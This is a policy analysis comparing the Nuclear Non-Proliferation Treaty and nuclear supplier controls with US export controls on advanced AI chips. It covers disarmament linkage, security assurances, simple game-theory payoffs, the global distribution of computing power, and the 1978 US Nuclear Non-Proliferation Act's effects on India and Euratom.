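Broken disarmament promises may make other states less willing to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which would matter even if no state left the treaty. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf calls this idea the linkage hypothesis. His *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) examines the arguments for and against it and concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation.

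In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a shorter version from International Security, Knopf separates several claims that people often treat as one. An existing arsenal might directly prompt another state to build one, as when Indian politicians and officials cite China's bomb as a reason for their own. It might also contribute to proliferation indirectly, if states that feel cheated refuse to help enforce the rules. Those who reject a link between disarmament and nonproliferation reply that governments seek the bomb because of regional rivals, so the size of the American arsenal hardly matters to them. Some expect disarmament to backfire, because allies that lose confidence in American protection might want weapons of their own.

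Knopf finds that none of these claims holds everywhere and infers that some linkage probably exists. This inference is weak, because the failure of a general rule against linkage shows only that linkage may exist in some cases. India's example also involves a nuclear-armed neighbour, which few states have.

Knopf's argument about fairness has better support. Since the 1990s the nuclear powers have asked other states to accept more intrusive inspections and limits on making reactor fuel, without completing their own side of the bargain. Psychological research suggests that people who feel unfairly treated will sometimes withhold cooperation even when doing so hurts them. Knopf adds that non-nuclear governments pay less attention to warhead totals than to policies, such as ratification of the test ban, that indicate whether a state means to keep its weapons permanently. This may be why the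 steep warhead cuts of the 1990s earned the nuclear powers so little credit.

Ford disagrees. In the New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, the only diplomatic benefit he finds from President Obama's disarmament policy is a better "atmosphere" at NPT meetings. Governments did not change their positions. In 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement met in Tehran and unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of the treaty. Knopf could reply that Obama also modernised the American arsenal, so other governments had reason to doubt his intentions. But with that argument, supporters of linkage can blame nearly any disappointment on insincerity.

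Todd Sechser took a more modest position in the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000). He thought few countries would build a bomb out of frustration with American hypocrisy. But the United States needed many of them to support export controls and sanctions, and he thought they would be less willing to help a government that broke its word. Diplomats never settled the matter, and Scheinman (2021) describes NPT parties as split into "rigid camps" over disarmament and its effects.

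Sechser's version is the most plausible and the most directly relevant to chips. The United States needs Malaysian customs officers to look for smuggled accelerators, and it is not worried that Malaysia will design its own in protest.

### Assurances against nuclear attack

A country that forgoes nuclear weapons may fear the countries that have them. Castañeda mentioned in his 1967 speech that some non-nuclear states wanted security guarantees and that the draft treaty did not provide any. The final treaty doesn't either. The nuclear powers addressed the guarantees separately, in the UN Security Council.

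The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, a week after the General Assembly had commended the NPT. In it, the Council recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would require it to act immediately, above all its nuclear-armed permanent members. It also welcomed the stated intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to assist a treaty party that suffered such an attack. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Algeria and France abstained. The obvious weakness was that an attacker with a permanent seat could veto any response.

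Resolution 984 followed in April 1995, six days before the conference that made the treaty permanent. In it, the Council took note of statements by all five nuclear-weapon states that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties to the NPT. China's assurance was unconditional, but the other four made an exception for a country that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed partner. Many non-nuclear states want a binding treaty instead of such statements, and stronger wording on this was among the passages removed from the 2026 draft.

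These assurances also cover only nuclear attack. The United States and Israel bombed Iran with conventional weapons, so they did not break any promise under Resolution 984. Ukraine had a broader assurance. When it joined the NPT in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government looking at these cases will not place much trust in a written assurance.

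Alliances offer more convincing protection, because American troops and joint planning come with the promise. An Arms Control Association article counts 31 countries under the American "nuclear umbrella", meaning the United States might use nuclear weapons to defend them. It also quotes a State Department advisory board calling the umbrella the "single most important reason many allies have forsworn nuclear weapons". The history of the negotiations supports this. Harries describes how West Germany and Japan bargained with Washington over nuclear protection while they pressed for disarmament language in the treaty.

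About 160 parties to the NPT have no American nuclear umbrella, so alliances cannot explain why most of the world joined. Alliances still matter out of proportion to the number of countries they protect, because those countries include Germany, Japan, Italy and South Korea, which could all have built a bomb fairly quickly. The United States provides this protection, not the NPT, and several European governments, including Germany's, have begun to supplement it by seeking nuclear arrangements with France and Britain.

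### Two neighbours and the bomb

Most members of the treaty, allied or not, gain from their neighbours' restraint. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why. Two neighbouring states each decide whether to build a bomb, and the numbers measure how well one of them does in each case.

| Bombs | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| This state abstains | 3 | 0 |
| This state arms | 4 | 1 |

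The state gains a point by arming whatever the neighbour does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour does not arm, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour does. The neighbour reasons the same way, so both arm and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both states would gain from a promise to abstain, but each would still be tempted to break it. Inspections reduce the temptation. Suppose there is a probability *p* that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the neighbour to arm as well. The cheat then scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, so on average it can expect

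1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*.

When *p* is greater than one third, this is less than the 3 the state would get by keeping its promise. With these numbers, inspectors could miss half of all cheats and still deter cheating. Deterring a state that cares more about being the only one with a bomb would require stricter inspection.

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes outside full international inspection, and each worried about what the other was doing. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' plants. They joined the NPT only some years later. So neighbours can agree on mutual restraint without a worldwide treaty, but with the NPT, most did not have to negotiate it pair by pair.

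The example also helps to explain why the treaty has kept its value despite Article VI's poor record. A state gains two points by moving from a world where both neighbours are armed to one where neither is, even if the United States never scraps another warhead. Harries reaches the same conclusion from the diplomatic record.

### The same neighbours and computing power

Now suppose the two neighbours are Malaysia and Indonesia, and each is deciding whether to have large amounts of advanced computing power. The figures, again illustrative, show how well Malaysia does.

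| Computing power | Indonesia lacks it | Indonesia has it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia lacks it | 2 | 1 |
| Malaysia has it | 5 | 4 |

Malaysia does better with AI chips whatever Indonesia does, just as it would with the bomb. But if both countries acquire chips, they score 4 each, compared with only 2 each if both abstain. The higher score reflects the economic value of computing, which warheads lack.

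With bombs, a state loses one point by abstaining and gains three if its neighbour abstains too. With computing power, Malaysia loses three points by abstaining and gains one from Indonesia's abstention, because it avoids facing a stronger competitor. Malaysia would therefore lose overall by agreeing to mutual restraint, however well inspectors enforced it. If the United States restricted both countries equally, it could not present each one's loss as compensation for the other's.

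This conclusion depends on the assumption that computing power is safe in many hands. Suppose instead that when both countries have it, they share a danger *c*. They might race to deploy AI systems that neither fully controls, for example. Each then scores 4 − *c*, and mutual abstention is better when

4 − *c* < 2, or *c* > 2.

With *c* at 2.5, both countries score 1.5 if both have computing power and 2 if neither does. Each still does best, at 5, if it alone has computing power, and worst, at 1, if only the other does. This is the same ranking as for the bomb, so the two countries would again have reason to want a treaty and inspectors. When *c* is above 3, the danger is so great that Malaysia would do better to go without computing power if Indonesia already had it. Each country would then try to get it first and make the other back down, but both would still rather neither had it than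 both did.

Much of the argument over nuclear-style controls on AI is in effect about the size of *c*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable.

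BIS's reasons for the chip rules don't supply that understanding, because they concern what embargoed countries might do with advanced AI. That is a danger to the United States and its partners from other countries' computing power, so it gives China no reason to abstain and Malaysia only a weak one. A danger that all possessors created and shared would give every country, including the United States, a reason to hold back.

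The example leaves out the fact that computing power comes in any quantity, so an agreement could cover only the largest installations and exempt hospitals and universities. It also leaves out the possibility that one country's AI could endanger everyone else. In that case Malaysia would bear part of the risk from American systems without the benefits, and would have reason to ask Washington for something like the pledge Castañeda wanted from the nuclear powers in 1967.

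### American aims for American AI

The chip rules include no such pledge, and American officials have said they want to stay ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in September 2022 that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens with his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

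The nuclear powers of 1968 had no intention of disarming soon either, but they told other governments that the inequality would end. Hatz describes an earlier American plan, proposed in 1946, to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union saw no such reassurance in it and rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this rejection that rivals will not consider an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

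The United States has made a few promises about AI in general. In November 2023 it joined China and other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and commits the signatories to cooperate in understanding the risks. A year later Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement limits how powerful American companies may make their AI systems. Negotiators dropped even the point about human control from the NPT review conference's draft in 2026.

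An American official could fairly object that Article VI is the wrong model. Warheads have no civilian use, so it made sense to ask the nuclear powers to get rid of theirs. Most licence-required countries want a share of AI and do not want the United States to give it up. If *c* is small, an American promise to hold back would do little for Malaysia, which would rather have the chips. The promise becomes valuable only if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify nuclear-style restrictions, and a government that defends its controls on those grounds will find it hard to explain why its own companies should face no limit.

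### What a broken promise is still good for

In January 1967 British officials planned to win over the West Germans by arguing that a review conference after five years would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear" if disarmament had stalled. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's chief negotiator, asked what was supposed to happen if a review found the record unsatisfactory, and nobody had a good answer. Harries observes that dissatisfied states can do little more than refuse to agree to a final document.

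Still, non-nuclear states have got some use out of the disarmament pledge. When the parties extended the treaty in 1995, they adopted a test ban as one of their aims, and governments finished negotiating it the following year. Negotiations had already begun, so the ban was only partly a result of the pledge. Three decades later in New York, supporters of the ban could defend it against the United States by citing commitments that the United States had accepted. The nuclear powers also send senior officials to every review conference to explain what they have done about disarmament. Their explanations are often poor, but countries without a treaty obligation do not have to give any.

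A disarmament pledge can also backfire. Harries warns that complaints about disarmament sometimes provide cover for governments that want to weaken non-proliferation. Iran, which the IAEA's board had found in breach of its safeguards agreement, told the 2026 conference that the United States, Britain and France were in "manifest violation" of their disarmament obligations. If Knopf is right that people resent a broken bargain, a state that ignores a promise may get less cooperation than if it had never made it.

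Even a badly kept pledge is useful to an excluded country, because the country can quote it. That is also a reason for Washington to be careful about what it promises. Brazil and its partners in the New Agenda Coalition quoted disarmament pledges when they criticised the nuclear-weapon states in May 2026. Six months later, BIS added Brazil to the countries that need licences for advanced chips. Brazil can call that unfair, but it has no American pledge on AI to quote.

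## What an excluded state gives up

Whether Brazil needs an American pledge on AI depends partly on how much it gives up under the chip rules. A Brazilian hospital network might want a thousand H100s to read scans, a bank the same number to detect fraud, and an army laboratory the same number to simulate weapons. Since November 2026, the seller has needed an American licence for each of these orders. The NPT restricts Brazil more narrowly. Brazil may not build a nuclear explosive, but it runs power reactors and enriches uranium under inspection.

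Goldschmidt, then chairman of the IAEA's Board of Governors, writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the treaty prohibits only nuclear explosions. In his reading, it allows every stage of fuel production, even those that could supply a bomb. He considered that freedom essential to the industrial countries that signed.

The treaty can allow so much partly because inspectors can test nuclear material to learn what it could be used for. By weighing and sampling it, they can tell ordinary reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium. Examining an AI chip doesn't show whether it will be used for civilian or weapons work, since the same chip can read medical scans and simulate a warhead. This is a practical reason to restrict the chip itself, but the restriction also affects the hospitals and the bank.

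### The general-purpose objection

According to Hatz's review of the literature, many critics of nuclear-style rules for AI argue first that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and society. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Most of the scholars Hatz reviews also decline to call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race, although they accept that it may include one in military applications.

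Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. Some researchers borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between AI powers. Others study nuclear failures for warnings, or cite plans from the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered radical forms of control. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, and Hatz counts the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" among the benefits of the comparison.

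This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't help a government that hopes chip controls will win the acceptance the NPT won. Such a government is applying a result from one field to the other, which Hatz agrees requires closer similarity, so her reply doesn't answer the objection on this point. The objection is misleading only when critics suggest that nuclear technology, unlike AI, mattered only to generals, because the governments that negotiated the NPT expected nuclear power to transform their economies.

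### Forecasts from the 1960s

At the end of October 1967 the United States had 16 working nuclear plants and 71 more under construction or planned. Resources' 1967 account *Atomic Power Plants* reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission expected between 120,000 and 170,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. A large new reactor at the time produced about 1,000 megawatts. The middle of the forecast range would have been close to 30 per cent of all American generating capacity, compared with little more than 1 per cent in 1967. The commission had raised its forecast repeatedly since 1962, when it expected 40,000 megawatts.

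Planners in Western Europe had similar hopes for nuclear power. They expected West Germany's capacity to grow from about 1,500 megawatts in 1970 to 25,000 in 1980, and Italy's from about 600 to 12,000.

The optimism lasted well after the treaty opened for signature. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* shows that American forecasts of nuclear capacity in 1980 peaked at 151,000 megawatts in 1971 and had fallen to 102,000 by 1974. Goodman and Krymm still expected the world to have 3.6 million megawatts by 2000, close to 40 per cent of all generating capacity.

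The United States actually had about 52,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 1980. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), the world had 400,000 at the end of 2025, a ninth of what Goodman and Krymm expected for 2000. Reactors supplied 9 per cent of the world's electricity that year, down from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. Germany has closed all its reactors, and Italy shut its last one in 1990.

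Governments in 1968 also thought they were bargaining over an economically important technology. They expected nuclear power to provide a large part of their future electricity, and they based their demands on that expectation. It turned out to be wrong, and today's hopes for AI may be just as wrong, but governments have to respond to chip rules before they can find out.

Reactors have closer substitutes than AI accelerators do. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility, estimated that power at a site in Alabama would cost 2.40 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour from a nuclear plant and 2.90 from a coal plant. So even if the treaty had banned reactors outright, a similar utility would have paid about a fifth more for its power. By June 1967 the authority considered the two costs about equal. Italy and Japan had less cheap coal and more to lose from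 a ban, but they too could have met their electricity needs without reactors. A company without accelerators can do the same arithmetic on ordinary processors, but too slowly to train a large model.

### Lost business and stolen secrets

West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that the treaty would handicap them in the new nuclear industry, because companies in the nuclear-weapon states could benefit from military research and theirs could not. Goldschmidt writes that the three were willing to renounce nuclear weapons only if they had complete freedom of action in civilian nuclear work.

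The complaints were especially strong in West Germany. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, surveyed them for the US Secretary of State. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, told parliament that the treaty must not widen the technological gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Helmut Schmidt, then a party leader in parliament, supported the treaty in principle but wanted an assurance that West Germany could compete freely for civilian business. Scientists disagreed about the harm it would do. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told ministers that German research could manage without the by-products of weapons work, but the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told legislators that the treaty would harm both industry and research.

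The critics also expected inspections to expose trade secrets. Some of the IAEA's inspectors would come from communist countries, and they might take home what they learned in a West German plant. One defence specialist in parliament thought Moscow could also delay civilian projects by claiming that they hid weapons work.

Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought the strongest opposition came from resentment of permanent second-class status and suspicion of a deal between Washington and Moscow, rather than from concern about industry. He may have been right about the politicians, but the industrial worries were also real. In the week the treaty came into force, West Germany signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together, which it would hardly have done if it had cared only about status.

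To answer the espionage complaint, President Johnson and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, offered in 1967 to open their countries' civilian plants to the IAEA, so that American and British companies would run the same risk. Goldschmidt was unimpressed, because both governments could still withhold any plant on security grounds. He compared them to a traveller who chooses which suitcase the customs officer may open. The Soviet Union refused to make even this limited offer. Western officials also pointed out that a country could reject any particular inspector.

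The more important answer was in the detailed inspection terms, which governments negotiated after the treaty came into force. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* limits inspections to the "exclusive purpose" of checking that nuclear material does not go into explosives. It requires the IAEA to avoid unduly interfering in how plants are run and to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Inspectors concentrate on the material, checking it at agreed "strategic points". At a fuel factory, for example, they can weigh the uranium that comes in and the fuel that goes out, and sample the stock in between, without learning how the company makes such high-quality pellets.

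The inspection terms did not satisfy everyone. One West German ambassador called industrial espionage a dead issue, but an Australian diplomatic message, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, records that another West German, Ramisch, said industry still considered it a major concern in making and processing fuel. Italy and Japan ratified the treaty only after India's nuclear test of 1974, which O'Mahoney (2020) credits with galvanising the treaty's supporters in the United States. The inspection terms removed an obstacle, but they did not bring these countries in by themselves.

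A similar arrangement would be harder to design for chips. Inspectors could count accelerators as they count fuel rods, but they could not tell from the count what the chips were computing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that monitoring those computations between countries would probably be too intrusive with the techniques then available. It could expose a bank's customer data or an AI developer's most valuable methods. West German manufacturers could let an inspector weigh their uranium without revealing anything comparable.

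### Where the AI computers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips. China had 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, a hundred times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let India import over three years.

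*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found data centres suitable for advanced AI development in only 32 countries. More than 150 countries had none, and Africa and South America had almost none. For internet servers in general, the World Bank calculates that the United States has 200 times as many per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries.

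The gap is likely to grow. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year, about 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide spending on data centres would reach almost $1 trillion.

This distribution has causes other than chip controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation, although all three were in the AI Diffusion Rule's top tier. All of Europe's reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* suggests that the time it takes to connect a data centre to electricity matters more than any other factor, including the price of power and tax incentives. A country under chip controls may face the same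 delays, in which case it would have few accelerators even if Washington lifted every restriction.

### Training a model and running one

What a country loses also depends on whether it wants to train its own AI models or only run them. Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

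A rough calculation shows how different the two needs are. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each of the model's weights and each token of training text, and running the model takes two. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, training requires

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

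One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 260,000 days for this, so a developer would need about 2,900 of them to finish in three months. The most advanced models take many times more computation.

Running the same model takes 200 billion operations per token. Suppose 10,000 hospital employees each use 20,000 tokens a day, and the chips reach only a tenth of their top speed, because running a model usually uses them less efficiently than training does. About five H100s working around the clock could handle that. The hospitals would need several times as many for busy hours, but still far fewer than for training.

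| Task, with illustrative assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Train the model once, in three months | 2,900 |
| Run it for 10,000 hospital employees | 5 |
| Run it for 30 million people at the same rate | 14,000 |
| Run it for 30 million people who use 100 times as much | 1.4 million |

The last row represents a country that makes heavy use of AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision and can use far more tokens than a person typing questions. All these figures will fall as chips and software improve, but their proportions show why a small allowance could be ample for a country of chatbot users and far too small a few years later. The AI Diffusion Rule's cap of about 50,000 H100s would have covered the third row more than three times over, but less than 4 per cent of the fourth.

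Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that better methods make a given model cheaper to train, but the supply of chips still determines how widely anyone can use it. Restrictions could therefore eventually hurt a country that never planned to train a frontier model, by limiting how widely it can use AI.

### Putting a price on restricted access

The best-known financial figures concern sellers, such as the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took over the 2025 halt to H20 sales in China. The excluded country's loss is harder to measure because nobody can observe what its companies would have done with the chips they could not buy.

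One way to approach it is to estimate a delay. Egan cites research showing that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A country with one *k*th of the leader's computing power could then match the leader's present model after

8 × log₂(*k*) months.

A state with half the leader's computing power is eight months behind, and a state with a tenth is about 27 months behind. The five American companies own about fourteen times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, which would put China roughly two and a half years behind.

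The real gap has been much smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. The formula exaggerates the gap because the American total is spread over several companies and many uses besides training, and because developers learn from each other. Egan notes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's answers. Restrictions still hindered DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

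Putting a money value on a delay requires guessing how much AI adds to growth. If it adds half a percentage point a year, a country that adopts it eight months late produces about a third of 1 per cent less than it otherwise would. In an economy of $450 billion, roughly the size of Malaysia's, that is $1.5 billion a year. The loss is proportional to the assumed growth figure, but even a tenth of this amount would be more than a hundred times the average sum the IAEA's technical cooperation programme has for each country it helps, so aid on the programme's scale could not compensate a country for a real delay in adopting AI.

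### Reasons the loss may be smaller

A defender of the controls could dispute that there is such a delay, first because the controls cover so few chips. Factories make hundreds of billions of chips a year, and only a few million are advanced AI accelerators. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments not restrict small-scale AI computing or chips for other purposes, and American rules mostly do not. A Chinese maker of washing machines can therefore buy nearly all the chips it needs. The controls do almost no direct harm to ordinary manufacturers and consumers in any country. Their narrow coverage does not help an AI company, because the accelerator is the one chip it cannot replace.

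Many companies can also rent chips, which removes most of their loss. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies and other providers, so a business can become a leading AI developer without owning its chips. A Malaysian bank can rent chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia and serve its customers as well as if it had bought them.

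Malaysian companies that want to own data centres gain much less from this, since the American owner earns the profit. The bank also depends on a foreign supplier that must follow American rules. ITU reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Egan, who wants the United States to export more computing power, says that America's traditional partners are increasingly concerned about this dependence and may look for other suppliers as a result. Chinese developers have the fewest options, because the November 2026 rule also restricts large-scale renting.

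Open-weight models help almost everyone, because someone else has already paid for the training. Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear parallel to this, since a government that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little to a hospital that wants help with paperwork. But a country with millions of heavy users still needs many chips to run them.

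Finally, many countries could not use large numbers of accelerators even if they had them. NDTV's *The New AI Cold War* puts the power demand of a single leading cluster at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 homes use. South Sudan, one of the embargoed countries, has less total generating capacity than that. It also has few engineers who could run such a site, so the controls deprive it of very little at present. They might deprive it of more if it built the power stations and trained the engineers.

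The argument that a country lacks the electricity to run the chips is much weaker for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which have attracted large data centres. Most of the loss from the controls falls on governments like these and China's, because they have the electricity, money and companies to use the chips. The NPT also required the most of countries that could have built nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, but it let them keep their nuclear industries, which they wanted more than the weapons.

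## Nuclear supplier controls imposed without consent

West Germany and Japan kept their nuclear industries under the NPT, but they depended on American fuel, and in 1978 the US Congress changed the terms of sale without asking them. A defender of chip controls can therefore object that restrictions on AI chips are export controls and should be compared with nuclear export controls. The sellers wrote those nuclear controls among themselves and tightened them several times. Buyers protested, but most kept buying. On this view, if rules set by sellers were enough for reactors and uranium, the United States hardly needs a treaty to restrict chips.

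### A list drawn up in Vienna

The export rule in Article III covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for work with nuclear material, but the treaty does not define such equipment, so an exporter could not tell whether a particular pump or valve counted. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what the rule covered. The Zangger Committee (2026) still updates the resulting "trigger list", so called because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA inspection. The committee's decisions are not legally binding, and each member carries them out through its own export laws.

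The Zangger Committee set three conditions for a buyer outside the NPT. The buyer must not use the material for nuclear explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on what it imports, and must not pass anything on to another state outside the treaty that refuses safeguards. India never agreed to these conditions, but the committee took them from Article III of the treaty and mostly added definitions. Any treaty party able to supply listed items can apply to join the committee, whose 39 members include China, Russia and South Africa. The treaty's 1975 review conference took note of the conditions, and a committee of the 1990 conference urged all states to adopt them.

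Oddly, the supplier controls required less inspection of states outside the treaty than the treaty required of its non-nuclear members. An outsider that imported a reactor had to accept inspection only of that reactor and its fuel, and could run another plant nearby without inspection.

### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, explains that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

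The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the main exporters, and he chose the meeting. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met secretly in London in April 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France, which had refused to sign the NPT, worried that buyers would see a "cartel" of nuclear haves. It attended only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

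By the end of 1975 the seven suppliers had agreed on guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, guard the material against theft, accept safeguards and ask before passing sensitive items on. The guidelines also covered technology, which the Zangger list had left out. The suppliers promised each other "restraint" in exports for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. They did not ban these exports, but a country that bought an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the seller's consent.

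Canada wanted to go further and require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of everything nuclear in the buyer's country, before any sale. France refused because this would impose the NPT on states that had rejected it. France also wanted the same guidelines for buyers inside and outside the treaty. The result was hard on the treaty's members, because the major exporters could now all decline to sell them enrichment technology even though their Article IV right covered it. States outside the treaty could still keep some of their plants uninspected.

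In November 1975 the group discussed admitting "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. It had grown to fifteen governments, all suppliers or potential suppliers, by the time the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. The members had agreed to publication partly to counter talk of a secret cartel. They had stopped meeting by the time the guidelines were published, and did not meet again until 1991.

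### Congress changes the terms

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law on 10 March 1978, when the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 25 countries, the IAEA and Euratom. The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of American exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, a requirement the London group had not managed to adopt. For existing customers, the condition applied to new licence applications after 18 months and to first shipments under older applications after two years.

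The Act also required customers to get American consent before they reprocessed American fuel. It ordered the President to renegotiate every existing agreement and seek consent rights over any fuel used in an American reactor. If Japan burned Canadian uranium in a General Electric reactor, for example, it would need Washington's permission to extract the plutonium. The President was to "vigorously seek" the same rights over goods that customers had already received.

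In return, Congress used the Act to promise a reliable fuel supply to countries with good non-proliferation policies. It also called for an international fuel authority and an interim stockpile, which could hold enough uranium to run a hundred large reactors for a year. Developing countries were to get help with other sources of energy.

GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the Act's fuel assurances had either failed to materialise or given other countries little incentive. The government had allocated no money to the promised energy assistance. By January 1981 the United States had revised its agreements with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, none of them a major proliferation concern. It had not yet revised its agreements with seventeen other countries and Euratom.

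### Fuel for Tarapur

The Act's hardest case was a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, with two American reactors. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their enriched uranium until 1993. The reactors were under safeguards, but other Indian plants were not, and India refused to open them to inspection. India considered the new condition discriminatory and said that the United States would violate the agreement if it refused to deliver the uranium.

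In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licensed American nuclear exports, concluded that two pending fuel shipments did not meet the Act's criteria. President Carter overruled it a month later and authorised almost 40 tonnes of uranium. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he warned Congress that India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken the agreement, and consider itself free to reprocess the fuel it already had. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. Blocking the President required both houses, so the shipments went ahead.

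This settled only those two shipments. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over the uranium supply, as India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1982). France did so, because it did not yet demand full-scope safeguards. It joined the NPT in 1992 and announced a year later that it would stop supplying India. Some Indian officials thought this was a ploy to make India sign the treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). Russia later sent a limited amount under a clause that let suppliers act to prevent a nuclear accident (RFE/RL, 2006).

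American pressure therefore lost the United States a customer without changing India's policy. It did more damage when nearly all suppliers later refused to sell to India. World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (2009) reports that the Tarapur reactors ran at half power for many months because India could not buy uranium abroad. India still did not join the treaty.

### Europe waits out an embargo

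Euratom's agreements with the United States dated from 1958 to 1960 and gave Washington no general say over reprocessing. The Act gave Euratom 30 days to agree to renegotiate. Euratom declined, and on 9 April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences for exports to all Euratom member states. In July Euratom agreed to "discuss" the agreements, on condition that the talks exclude reprocessing for the time being, and licensing resumed on the 20th. Three years after the Act, Euratom had still not entered into what it considered negotiations, and the President was renewing its exemption every year.

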